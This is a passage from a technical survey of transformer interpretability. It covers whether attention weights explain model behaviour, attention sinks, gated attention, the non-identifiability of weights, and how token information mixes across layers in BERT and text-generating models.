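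Bibal and colleagues do not take a side. They observe that the papers in the debate are hard to compare because they use different tasks, embeddings and architectures, and that how to evaluate faithfulness is still an open question. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* predicted that the debate would not be settled soon. Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side had a solid theoretical foundation. After analyzing a one-layer network mathematically, they preferred gradient methods and LIME. Bastings and Filippova had already argued for methods that score input tokens directly, including gradients and deletions, without endorsing any one of them. They reasoned that these methods are meant to find the relevant tokens and typically take into account the whole computation from embeddings to output, whereas attention weights reflect only one point in it.

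Researchers now treat attention weights as clues that need checking. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) says that attention is often a visualization aid rather than a definitive explanation. A review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, concludes that attention is a partial signal that helps researchers form hypotheses, which they must then test by changing the network. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe list Wiegreffe's own 2019 paper among those that identified limitations of attention. They add that newer research still presents attention patterns as maps of important inputs, but more often backs them with causal tests.

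The 2019 defence, that attention offers one explanation among others, is also still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats it to support a model that assigns attention weights to the sentences of a legal case. As further support, the paper reports how the predictions change when the sentences with the highest weights are missing.

Almost all of this evidence concerns classifiers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) examined the same question in four small text-generating models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. In every layer and head, they added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax. Unlike Jain and Wallace's substitutions, this changed the weights while the network was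 running, so later layers could respond. At the strongest setting, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent.

The added attention brought no net gain in the models' use of context. Dangal and Shakya found no effect in two of the models, mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in a third, and signs of harm in the largest, which they tested with only two random seeds. They confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, but the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The experiment also covers only one kind of change, so it cannot show that attention weights are generally unimportant. Dangal and Shakya interpret the results to mean that these small words contribute "through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive".

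## What an attention weight leaves out of its own layer

In the attention formula, each weight multiplies a vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the sum. This is one possible reason the extra attention in Dangal and Shakya's experiment brought no net gain.

### Weights and the vectors they multiply

Each head adds up weighted value vectors, and the layer then multiplies the heads' outputs by one more learned matrix. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so that matrix can just as well multiply each value vector before the addition. One head's contribution to position $i$ is therefore

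$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(h_j), \qquad f(h_j) = W_O W_V h_j ,$$

where $W_O$ is the part of the last matrix that belongs to this head. (BERT also adds learned constants, which do not affect the argument.) Position $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(h_j)$, and the length of this vector is the weight multiplied by the length of $f(h_j)$.

Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 5. The first contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second one of length 0.5. An attention heatmap would show the first token nine times as strongly as the second, although the second adds more than five times as much to the output.

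In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight, and called this norm-based analysis. They applied it to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the length of $f(h_j)$ typically varied by about 22 percent around its average, and in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of this variation came from the learned matrices. The incoming hidden states differed less in length, probably because the previous layer ends with a normalization.

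The difference matters most for the separator, the token that BERT adds at the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that many heads give the separator very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions of masked words. They guessed that a head puts its weight there when it has nothing relevant to collect, and Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements support this. For the separator, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69, so larger weights tended to fall on shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. When each weight is multiplied by the length of its vector, the special tokens and punctuation marks contribute little.

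Vector length also depends on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency, with the most common word first, and correlated this rank with the average length of the word's transformed vectors. The correlation was 0.75, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors. For the attention weights, it was 0.06. When they excluded special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. The weights therefore favour rarer words slightly, but BERT discounts common words mainly through the lengths of the vectors, which an attention heatmap doesn't show.

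Attention can be checked against human judgment in translation, because people can mark which words correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times and matched each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector. For the English word that the model had just received as input, the error rate against human alignments in the best layer was 29.8 percent using weights and 25.0 percent using weighted vectors. Two conventional alignment tools had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent. For the word that the model was about to produce, the best layers had error rates of 47.7 percent using weights and 41.4 percent using weighted vectors. Some of the mismatch between attention and word alignments therefore comes from ignoring the vectors, but more comes from assuming that the weights concern the next word.

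A vector's length is also an incomplete measure of its effect. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a short vector can be decisive if later operations are very sensitive to its direction.

### Attention sinks

Large text-generating models have an even more extreme version of the separator. Many of their heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is usually a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. These made up 46 percent of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 percent of the 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter model, and 78 percent of the 16,128 in the 405-billion-parameter model. The token's meaning has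 little to do with the weight it receives. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks form even when the text consists of random tokens.

The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is a good match, and the first token is visible from every later position. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits this account to Xiao and colleagues, who named the phenomenon in 2023.

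Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the start marker. In the text they examined, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore makes a large change to the hidden state after an apostrophe, while a heavy weight on the start marker means that it is making almost no change.

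Barbero and colleagues argue that large models need idle heads because too much mixing would make the vectors at different positions alike. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the hidden states. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in models trained on longer texts. This fits their argument, since a longer text offers more to mix, but it does not rule out other causes.

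A sink token can contribute almost no content and still be indispensable. In one of Barbero and colleagues' small models, which always had the start marker in first place during training, removing the marker eliminated the sink and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, though text without the marker was also unlike anything in that model's training data. An erasure test would rank the marker as very important, while norm-based analysis would rank it near the bottom. Both can be right, because the marker adds little to the sum but takes up weight that would otherwise let in the vectors of other tokens. A model trained without a fixed marker formed its sink on whatever token came first. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles such results in a similar way, suggesting that many of the heads with sinks may be expendable even if the token itself is not.

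The sink can appear suddenly. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports that in Llama-2-7B, the weight on the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps around layer 2, where the hidden state at that position also becomes much longer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that such extreme values arise within one layer rather than gradually. A long hidden state can still produce a short value vector, because these models normalize the hidden state before attention and the value matrix can then shrink it.

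### Models without sinks

If sinks arise because a head must spend all its weight, they should disappear once the head has another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave it one by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

$$o_i^{\text{gated}} = g_i \odot \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g h_i).$$

The network computes the gate $g_i$ from the hidden state at position $i$. The gate contains one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the output, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A gate near 0 turns the head off for that position. Qiu and colleagues trained 15-billion-parameter models with several kinds of gate. The table shows the average share of attention on the first token and the average size of the largest value in the hidden states.

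| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate for each head, after the weighted sum | 4.8% | 94 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Applied to value vectors before the sum | 29.7% | 125 |
| Independent of the input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Restricted to values between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 |

Of these gates, only the one that could turn off a single head at a single position nearly eliminated the sink. The gate on the value vectors removed most of the extreme hidden values, but the first token's share of attention fell only from 46.7 percent to just under 30 percent. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require extreme values, though the drop leaves open that those values may contribute.

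Another remedy, which Miller proposed in 2023, is to add a constant to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights can add up to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned version of this is also a gate. If $s_j$ are the attention scores and $b$ is the learned number, then

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_m e^{s_m}} = \alpha_j \cdot \sigma\Big(\log\sum_m e^{s_m} - b\Big).$$

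The second factor is the same for every token, so it does not change their ranking. It only reduces the total that the head passes on when no score is high.

Gates of this kind are now used outside experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes them in Qwen3.5, in the quarter of layers that use full attention. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) confirms that the concentration on the first token develops during training in models without a gate and is much weaker in models with one. Gates help mainly when engineers extend a model to texts longer than those it trained on. On a test with 128,000 tokens, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7, but at the training length of 32,000 tokens the two were nearly equal. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) supports the explanation that a head has to distribute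 a fixed total of attention, but cautions that the evidence stops at 128,000 tokens and comes from a model unlike those now deployed.

A gate makes attention heatmaps look more sensible but no more complete. The weights in Qiu and colleagues' model still add up to 1, and the gate that removed the sink had an average value of only 0.12. A weight of 0.5 on an interesting word may therefore come from a head that is almost switched off. Because the gate removes the heavy weight on the first token that could otherwise suggest an idle head, the reader has to check the gate's value as well.

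*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) warns that sinks which look alike can result from different computations. Some suppress a head's output, while others share information between positions, so a sink does not always mean that the head is idle. In image models, for example, researchers have interpreted some sinks as places where the network gathers information about the whole picture and passes it on. Sinks also behave differently in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that these sinks move from one pass to the next and that masking them during generation causes only small losses.

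### Different weights with the same output

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a head's transformed vectors for them contain one number each: 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) produce an output of 2, and so do the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The first heatmap highlights the outer tokens and the second highlights the middle one, but the rest of the network receives the same number in both cases.

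Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens in real attention heads whenever the text is long enough. Let the rows of a matrix $T$ be the transformed vectors of the $n$ tokens, and let the row vector $a$ hold the weights for one position. The head's output is $aT$. A different set of weights $a+\delta$ gives the same output if it meets three conditions:

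$$\delta T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \delta_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The first condition keeps the output the same, and the other two ensure that the new weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. Every row of $T$ comes from a value vector with $d_v$ numbers, where $d_v$ is 64 in BERT. The rank of $T$ is therefore at most $d_v$, so the first condition gives at most $d_v$ independent equations for the $n$ unknown changes. The second condition adds one more equation. If $n$ is greater than $d_v + 1$, there are more unknowns than equations, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions of change satisfy the first two conditions.

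The third condition limits how far the weights can move in those directions. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step keeps them all positive. The largest possible step along $\delta$ is the smallest value of $a_j/|\delta_j|$ among the entries where $\delta_j$ is negative.

In the three-token example, $d_v$ is 1, and (−1, 2, −1) is the only direction in which the weights can change without changing the output. Starting from the first set of weights, a step of 0.3 in this direction gives the second set, and the largest possible step, 0.4, gives (0, 1, 0). A step of 0.1 in the opposite direction gives (0.5, 0, 0.5). So the weight on the middle token can be anything from 0 to 1 with the same output.

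Brunner and colleagues note an exception when almost all the weight is on one token. The other weights are then close to zero, so there is hardly any room to move in a direction that would lower them. In the example, the output can be close to 1 only if nearly all the weight is on the first token.

The proof does not show that the weights are non-unique for a short sentence such as "The film is not interesting", which has six positions. For a film review of 179 tokens, however, the weights in each BERT head can change in at least 114 independent directions without changing the head's output. This non-uniqueness is stricter than the kind Jain and Wallace demonstrated, because the head's whole output vector stays exactly the same, while their alternative weights kept only the final prediction nearly the same.

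### Effective attention and the limit set by the keys

To isolate the part of the weights that affects the output, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part that $T$ turns into zero:

$$a^{\text{eff}} = a - \text{projection of } a \text{ onto } \{\delta : \delta T = 0\}.$$

The result is called effective attention. Its entries need not add up to 1, and some can be negative. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which again gives an output of 2.

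On the Wikipedia passages, effective attention was identical to the ordinary weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from them as the texts got longer. The peak on the separator in BERT's middle layers and a sharp peak on punctuation in the last few layers both disappeared. The norm-based analysis also removes the separator peak, but for a different reason. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that effective attention accounts only for whether part of a weight cancels out, and changes nothing for short texts, whereas the lengths of the vectors matter in short and long texts alike.

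Effective attention is doubtful as an explanation in its own right. It is the set of numbers with the smallest sum of squares among all the sets that would produce the head's output, and the network did not compute it. In the example, it gives the third token three times the score of the first because their values are 3 and 1, whichever weights the head used.

Brunner and colleagues' proof shows that other weights would give the same output, but not that the head could have produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter had criticized a similar gap in Jain and Wallace's experiments. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) considers which weights a head can produce. A head computes its scores from queries and keys with $d_k$ numbers each, so the table of scores for all pairs of positions has a rank of at most $d_k$. The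 head can produce alternative weights only if some table within this limit yields them.

To test whether this restriction matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews, with keys of 64 numbers. They chose reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights for each. Every set required a table of scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

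This corrects the proof but does not show that the original weights are unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues built their alternatives from random combinations. Random tables almost always have the highest possible rank, so suitable alternatives might exist that random sampling would almost never find. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, but still tend not to be unique.

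They propose either shortening the keys or giving the value vectors at least as many numbers as the longest permitted text has tokens. Neither change reduced accuracy overall on ten text classification datasets. With value vectors of 512 numbers, the weights in a trained model were unique up to about 380 tokens rather than 512, because the trained vectors were not all independent. Even when the weights are unique, they are only one of the two factors in each contribution.

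### After the weighted sum

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the norm-based analysis to the residual connection and layer normalization, the two steps that follow attention. They split the resulting vector at position $i$ into a part $c_i$ that comes from other positions and a part $p_i$ that comes from position $i$ itself, through attention or the residual connection. The split is exact apart from a learned constant, because normalization divides every part by the same standard deviation. The mixing ratio is

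$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert + \lVert p_i\rVert}.$$

The table gives the average ratio per layer for BERT and for RoBERTa, a model of the same design with a different training procedure.

| Steps included | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Also the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Also layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

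The old vector at each position dominates the result, even though the weights alone make it look as if nearly everything comes from the context. Abnar and Zuidema had earlier allowed for the residual connection by assuming that it counts as much as attention. This gives a ratio of about 49 percent for BERT, still more than twice the measured value.

Attention's output is so small because BERT's learned matrices shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length, and because much of the weight falls on short vectors, such as the separator token's. Layer normalization also reduces the context's share a little, because its learned scaling shrinks attention's output more than the old vector. Smaller models mix in more context, with an average mixing ratio of 37 percent in the smallest BERT and 15 percent in the largest.

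Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this explains why researchers could often replace learned attention patterns with uniform ones with little loss in performance. As expected, the ratio is higher at masked positions, where BERT has to guess a missing word from its context. There it reaches 19 to 30 percent in the middle and later layers, compared with 15 to 20 percent overall. Context can still matter when the ratio is low, because its effect accumulates over twelve layers, and the vector that "not" adds at the position of "interesting" may reverse the classification even if it is short.

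The feed-forward block, which comes next, cannot bring in information from other tokens, but it can change how much of each token's contribution remains. Suppose one of its 3,072 internal units receives +3 from "interesting" and −2 from "not", and its nonlinear function $\phi$ keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The unit outputs $\phi(3 - 2) = 1$. Applying $\phi$ to each contribution separately and adding the results would give $3 + 0 = 3$, so a simple sum over tokens cannot describe what the unit does.

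Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, divided the output among the tokens with integrated gradients, using zero as the baseline. If the contributions to a unit are $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with the sum $S$, token $j$ receives

$$x_j\int_0^1 \phi'(tS)\,dt = x_j\,\frac{\phi(S)}{S}.$$

The function thus multiplies every token's contribution to that unit by the same factor, which is close to 0 if the function suppresses the unit and close to 1 if it lets the total through. A token that contributes mainly to suppressed units loses influence relative to the others, so the token that contributed most before the block may not contribute most after it.

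Kobayashi and colleagues compared maps of these contributions before and after each step, and measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. The feed-forward step changed the map by 0.21 on average in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, with the largest changes in BERT's third layer and its ninth to eleventh. Among the 50 pairs of tokens that this step amplified most in each layer, many were pieces of the same word or words in the same multi-word expression, which suggests that the feed-forward step helps to assemble larger units. Frequent co-occurrence alone did not explain the pattern, because its correlation with the amplification was only 0.06 to 0.14. One of the researchers categorized the pairs by hand, so the exact share in each category is less certain than the general tendency.

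The following steps undid much of this change. In most layers, the vector that the second residual connection adds back is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. The next layer normalization also tends to shrink the few dimensions where that output has unusually large values, which account for most of the feed-forward step's effect. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1 percent of dimensions that normalization scales down most, the average change from the feed-forward step fell to 0.09 in BERT, less than half its earlier value, and to 0.02 in GPT-2. The cancellation was weaker in BERT's tenth and eleventh layers and in GPT-2's early layers, where the feed-forward step had changed the map relatively strongly. The two text-generating models in the study had fewer than 130 million parameters, so the balance may differ in today's large ones.

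A map of the whole layer is more accurate than a map of attention weights, but it still reduces each contribution to a length. It could show that "not" contributes more to the vector at "interesting" after the feed-forward block than before it. The same increase would appear whether the block reversed the adjective's meaning or only made it more emphatic.

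## Why a position in a deep layer no longer stands for one word

A map of contributions has one row and one column for each position, labeled with the word at that position. The labels are correct at the input, where each position's vector is the embedding of its word. In the tenth layer, however, a large weight on the position of "interesting" applies to a vector that nine layers have already changed. Interpreting it as a weight on the word assumes that the vector still represents that word.

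Brunner and colleagues found that three common practices assume, without any justification, that a position in a deep layer still stands for its original word. Researchers visualize attention in deep layers as lines between words. They add up the attention that a position receives over several layers or heads, although the position may hold a different mixture of words each time. They also train classifiers on hidden states to learn what a network represents about a word, without checking how much information about the word those states still contain. Brunner and colleagues' examples include the papers that introduced the transformer and BERT.

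The assumption that a position in a deep layer stands for one word is doubtful because of mixing, the spread of information from many tokens into each hidden state. The original word may still be recoverable from the hidden state alone, since this requires only enough information to distinguish it from other words. But a heatmap over words depends on each hidden state being mostly about its original word, with little information from other tokens.

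### Removing attention weights with and without an encoder

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests whether the weights in an attention layer show which of that layer's inputs matter. This is a lower standard than Jain and Wallace's, because the inputs are hidden states and the test does not determine which words those states represent.

Serrano and Smith trained classifiers on four datasets: Yahoo questions on ten topics, film reviews with ten possible ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five. Half of the networks had one attention layer over all the words. The others were hierarchical, with attention first over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences. In these, they tested only the sentence layer. They combined each design with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that mixes each input only with its near neighbours, and with no encoder.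 Across the four datasets, this gave 24 models, 16 of them with an encoder.

To remove a set of positions $R$, they set its weights to zero and rescaled the others so that they again added up to 1:

$$\alpha_t^{\text{new}}=\frac{\alpha_t}{\sum_{s\notin R}\alpha_s}\ \text{ for } t\notin R,\qquad \alpha_t^{\text{new}}=0\ \text{ for } t\in R.$$

Without the rescaling, the weighted sum could shrink to a size that never occurred in training. Only the output layer then ran again, and the encoder's hidden states stayed the same. Removing the position of "not" therefore leaves whatever the encoder has already copied from "not" into other positions.

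In the first test, Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the input with the highest weight to that of removing another chosen at random. Removing the top-weighted input nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and most exceptions were near ties. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often almost the same. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, 84 to 90 percent of the texts kept their label whichever of the two inputs was removed. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since these models typically compute attention over ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that several sentences may each contain enough evidence for the label, as in a question about sports that mentions the sport repeatedly.

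In the second test, Serrano and Smith removed inputs one at a time from the top of a ranking until the label changed, which they call a decision flip. With a good ranking, the decision should flip after few removals. Finding the smallest set of inputs whose removal flips the decision would mean trying every subset, so they compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the winning label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight.

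This gradient differs from gradient saliency, which uses the derivative with respect to a word's embedding. The output layer here is linear with a softmax, so the derivative has a simple form. If $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$, $\theta_k$ is that label's learned vector, and $c$ is the winning label, then

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \alpha_t}=p_c\Big(\theta_c-\sum_k p_k\theta_k\Big)\cdot h_t .$$

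The gradient ranking thus depends on the content of the hidden state $h_t$ and on how the output layer uses it.

In the models with an encoder, ranking weights by attention often flipped decisions sooner than a random order, but in many cases it did much worse than the gradient ranking. In all 16, the texts that the gradient ranking flipped sooner outnumbered those that attention flipped sooner by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of them, the gradient ranking found a smaller set of weights that flipped the decision for more than half of the test texts. The gradient ranking has an advantage in this test because it estimates the effect of changing a weight, which is close to what the test measures. Even so, the smaller sets it found do flip the decision, and the attention ranking did not find them.

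Many decisions flipped only after Serrano and Smith removed a large share of the inputs. This was most striking in the recurrent models with a single attention layer, which usually computed attention over hundreds of words. Softmax tends to give a few of these words high weights and all the others tiny ones, and the label often stayed the same when those few were removed. Decisions flipped after far fewer removals in models with a convolutional encoder, and after fewer still in models without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked the inputs about as well as the gradient or better, but the product of the two often ranked them better than either alone.

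Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the decisive information from a few words over many hidden states. The decisions of the models without an encoder also flipped sooner under random removal, so they may have been more fragile in general. That fragility could explain some of the drop in the number of removals, but it does not by itself explain why attention caught up with the gradient. Jain and Wallace's control encoder, which also kept words separate, had shown a similar improvement.

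Attention heatmaps were most reliable in the models without an encoder, which were also the least accurate. Among the models with one attention layer, those without an encoder were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones. Serrano and Smith tested only text classification and the last attention layer of each model, and they caution that self-attention with many heads, as in a transformer, may behave differently.

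### How much of a word remains in BERT

Brunner and colleagues measured recovery and mixing in BERT. They used 408 sentence pairs from a collection of paraphrases, with an average of 58 tokens per pair, and recorded the hidden state at every position in every layer.

To test whether input tokens can be recovered, Brunner and colleagues trained a map from the hidden states of one layer back to the input embeddings. They applied the map to sentences it had not been trained on and, from the tokens of the same text, chose the one whose input embedding was closest to the result. Random guessing would be right 1.7 percent of the time. A linear map recovered 93 percent of the tokens from the last layer. Since each input embedding includes the position, the map could in principle recover the position instead of the word. Brunner and colleagues argue that position does not fully explain the result,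 because earlier research had found that BERT discards much of the positional information after the third layer.

The way a word is encoded also changes from layer to layer. A map trained on the first layer recovered fewer than 70 percent of the tokens when applied to the last two, while a map trained on the last layer worked at least as well on nearly all the earlier ones. A position is still more closely linked to its own word than to neighbouring ones, in the sense that maps Brunner and colleagues trained to recover a neighbouring word did much worse than those for the word at the same position. The maps for neighbouring words also did worse in deeper layers and for more distant neighbours.

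To measure mixing, they calculated how sensitive each hidden state is to every input word. The share of word $i$ in the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $l$ is

$$c_{ij}^{(l)}=\frac{\big\lVert \partial h_j^{(l)}/\partial x_i\big\rVert}{\sum_k \big\lVert \partial h_j^{(l)}/\partial x_k\big\rVert}.$$

The table shows how a position's connection to its own word weakens.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own word | Positions where another token has a larger share |
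|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

With 58 tokens, an equal share would be 1.7 percent. After the last layer, the word at a position still has about six times that, but the other tokens together have nearly 90 percent.

A small calculation shows how a vector can be mostly about other words and still identify its own. Suppose that each word enters the network as a single number $x$, and that the hidden state at "interesting" in some layer is

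$$\big(x_{\text{interesting}},\ 3x_{\text{not}},\ 3x_{\text{is}},\ 3x_{\text{film}}\big).$$

The derivatives with respect to the four words have lengths 1, 3, 3 and 3, so "interesting" has a 10 percent share. Yet a linear map that keeps only the first number recovers the word perfectly. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, enough to hold a distinct trace of the original word alongside much larger contributions from the context. The next layer does not have to use that trace. If an attention head puts a heavy weight on the position of "interesting" but its value matrix passes on only the second number, the head transmits information about "not".

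### What the percentages depend on

Brunner and colleagues calculated their shares from gradients. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that gradients measure only sensitivity and ignore the effect of the input vector itself. In the paper's experiments, gradient methods explained a model's decisions relatively well but were unsuitable for analysing individual layers.

Estimates of how much the context contributes to a vector differ widely. Kobayashi and colleagues, who measure a layer up to its first normalization, find that the context supplies only 18.8 percent of a BERT vector in an average layer. Brunner and colleagues, who use gradients, put its share at almost 70 percent after the first layer alone. Only the gradient measure includes the feed-forward block, which may account for some of the difference, but the two measures also add up contributions differently.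 Brunner and colleagues add the lengths of all the separate contributions, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the context's contributions together first and then measure the length of the result. For example, fifty contributions from the context, each of length 0.1 and all at right angles to one another, have a total length of 5, but their sum is a vector of length 0.7. If the word's own contribution has length 1, its share is 17 percent by the first calculation and 59 percent by the second.

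Small amounts of mixing accumulate across layers. If each of twelve layers replaced 18.8 percent of a vector with context, and nothing of the original word returned from other positions, about 8 percent of the word would remain at the end. This estimate is too crude to confirm the 10.7 percent that Brunner and colleagues measured, but it shows that modest mixing in each layer can produce a heavily mixed vector. The trend is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

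Words also mix unevenly. From the fourth layer on, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs contribute a larger share to their own positions than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do. Near neighbours contribute most at every depth, although distant words gain influence in later layers. In one of Brunner and colleagues' examples, the position of "long" in "long-term" draws mainly on "term" and on the same two words in the paired sentence, and hardly at all on the hyphen. The position of the verb "fit" draws first on its neighbours and later on its object, "strategy".

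Some positions come to hold information about the whole sentence. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained simple classifiers on the average of BERT's hidden states and used gradients to find which positions contributed most. When the task was to estimate a sentence's length, the separator and the full stop contributed most in the higher layers. The vectors for these two tokens still varied with their place in the sentence, while those for "the" and "and" no longer showed this pattern. When the task was to detect that two neighbouring words had been swapped, the vectors at the swapped positions contributed most. A heavy weight on a full stop in a late layer may therefore have little to do with punctuation.

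BERT also separates different uses of a token, even though they start from the same embedding. Its vocabulary contains the word piece "s", which can form a plural noun or a present-tense verb. After the first few layers, the hidden states for the two uses fall into separate groups, and the verb endings lie close to whole verbs such as "does". A heatmap would label both uses "s".

### The claim that token identity is lost

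In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study how language models represent abstraction, for example by measuring the attention between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They abandoned this approach because, they write, hidden states in deeper layers no longer correspond to individual tokens, which is a stronger conclusion than Brunner and colleagues drew.

Their evidence is that the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and its original embedding "dropped substantially" by the middle layers, though they give no figures. Even a large drop would not show that the token's identity is lost, because the similarity also falls when a layer rotates the vector or adds something to it. Brunner and colleagues had seen the same kind of decline in BERT when they compared hidden states directly with the embeddings, but a linear map still recovered most of the tokens.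 The drop is better evidence that a deep vector is no longer just a copy of the word's embedding.

Abdelhalim and colleagues also disturbed the network's computation by shuffling the token embeddings, adding noise to the attention scores or swapping positions, and report that the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. If so, an orderly map is poor evidence that a head has found a relation between two words. The result is plausible because some heads put most of their weight on the previous position whatever word is there, which would produce a neat diagonal even for shuffled words. But Abdelhalim and colleagues again give no figures, and they don't define when a map counts as structured.

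The other half of the paper does contain measurements. It covers a common test of what embeddings represent, in which researchers train a model to predict a word's properties from its embedding. The properties come from lists compiled by psychologists and linguists, such as the typical features of several hundred everyday concepts. Abdelhalim and colleagues ran this test with the true properties, with shuffled properties that kept only the sparsity and range of the original table, and with random numbers. They also estimated a ceiling for each table by having the model predict the table from itself.

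| Property list | True properties (ceiling) | Shuffled properties (ceiling) | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, 541 concepts | 0.25 (0.27) | 0.10 (0.13) | 0.01 |
| Buchanan, 4,436 concepts | 0.18 (0.22) | 0.06 (0.11) | 0.01 |
| Binder, 535 concepts | 0.74 (0.90) | 0.30 (0.59) | 0.01 |

The scores for McRae and Buchanan measure how well the ten highest-ranked predictions match the listed properties, and those for Binder are rank correlations. Shuffling the properties reduced the McRae score from 0.25 to 0.10 and cut the other two by a similar proportion, which does not support Abdelhalim and colleagues' statement that the shuffled properties scored nearly as high as the true ones. The scores do suggest that the model can predict meaningless properties far better than random numbers, so part of a high score comes from the structure of the property table and not from the embeddings'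 meaning.

Another control replaced each concept's correct category with a random one and left its other properties intact. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The overall score barely depends on whether the categories are right, which is a good reason not to cite it as evidence that a model represents abstraction. The result is less informative about the other properties. All of these tests used embeddings from before the first layer, where no mixing has taken place, so they provide no evidence about whether positions in deep layers still represent their words.

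### Text-generating models

Most of the evidence so far comes from recurrent classifiers and BERT. Text-generating models pass information only forwards, so the first position can contain information only from its own token, and each later position can draw on more tokens, up to all of them at the last.

In fact, the last position almost certainly identifies the entire text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for standard text-generating transformers. For two different texts $s$ and $s'$, they consider the squared distance between the vectors at the last position, as a function of the network's learned constants $\theta$:

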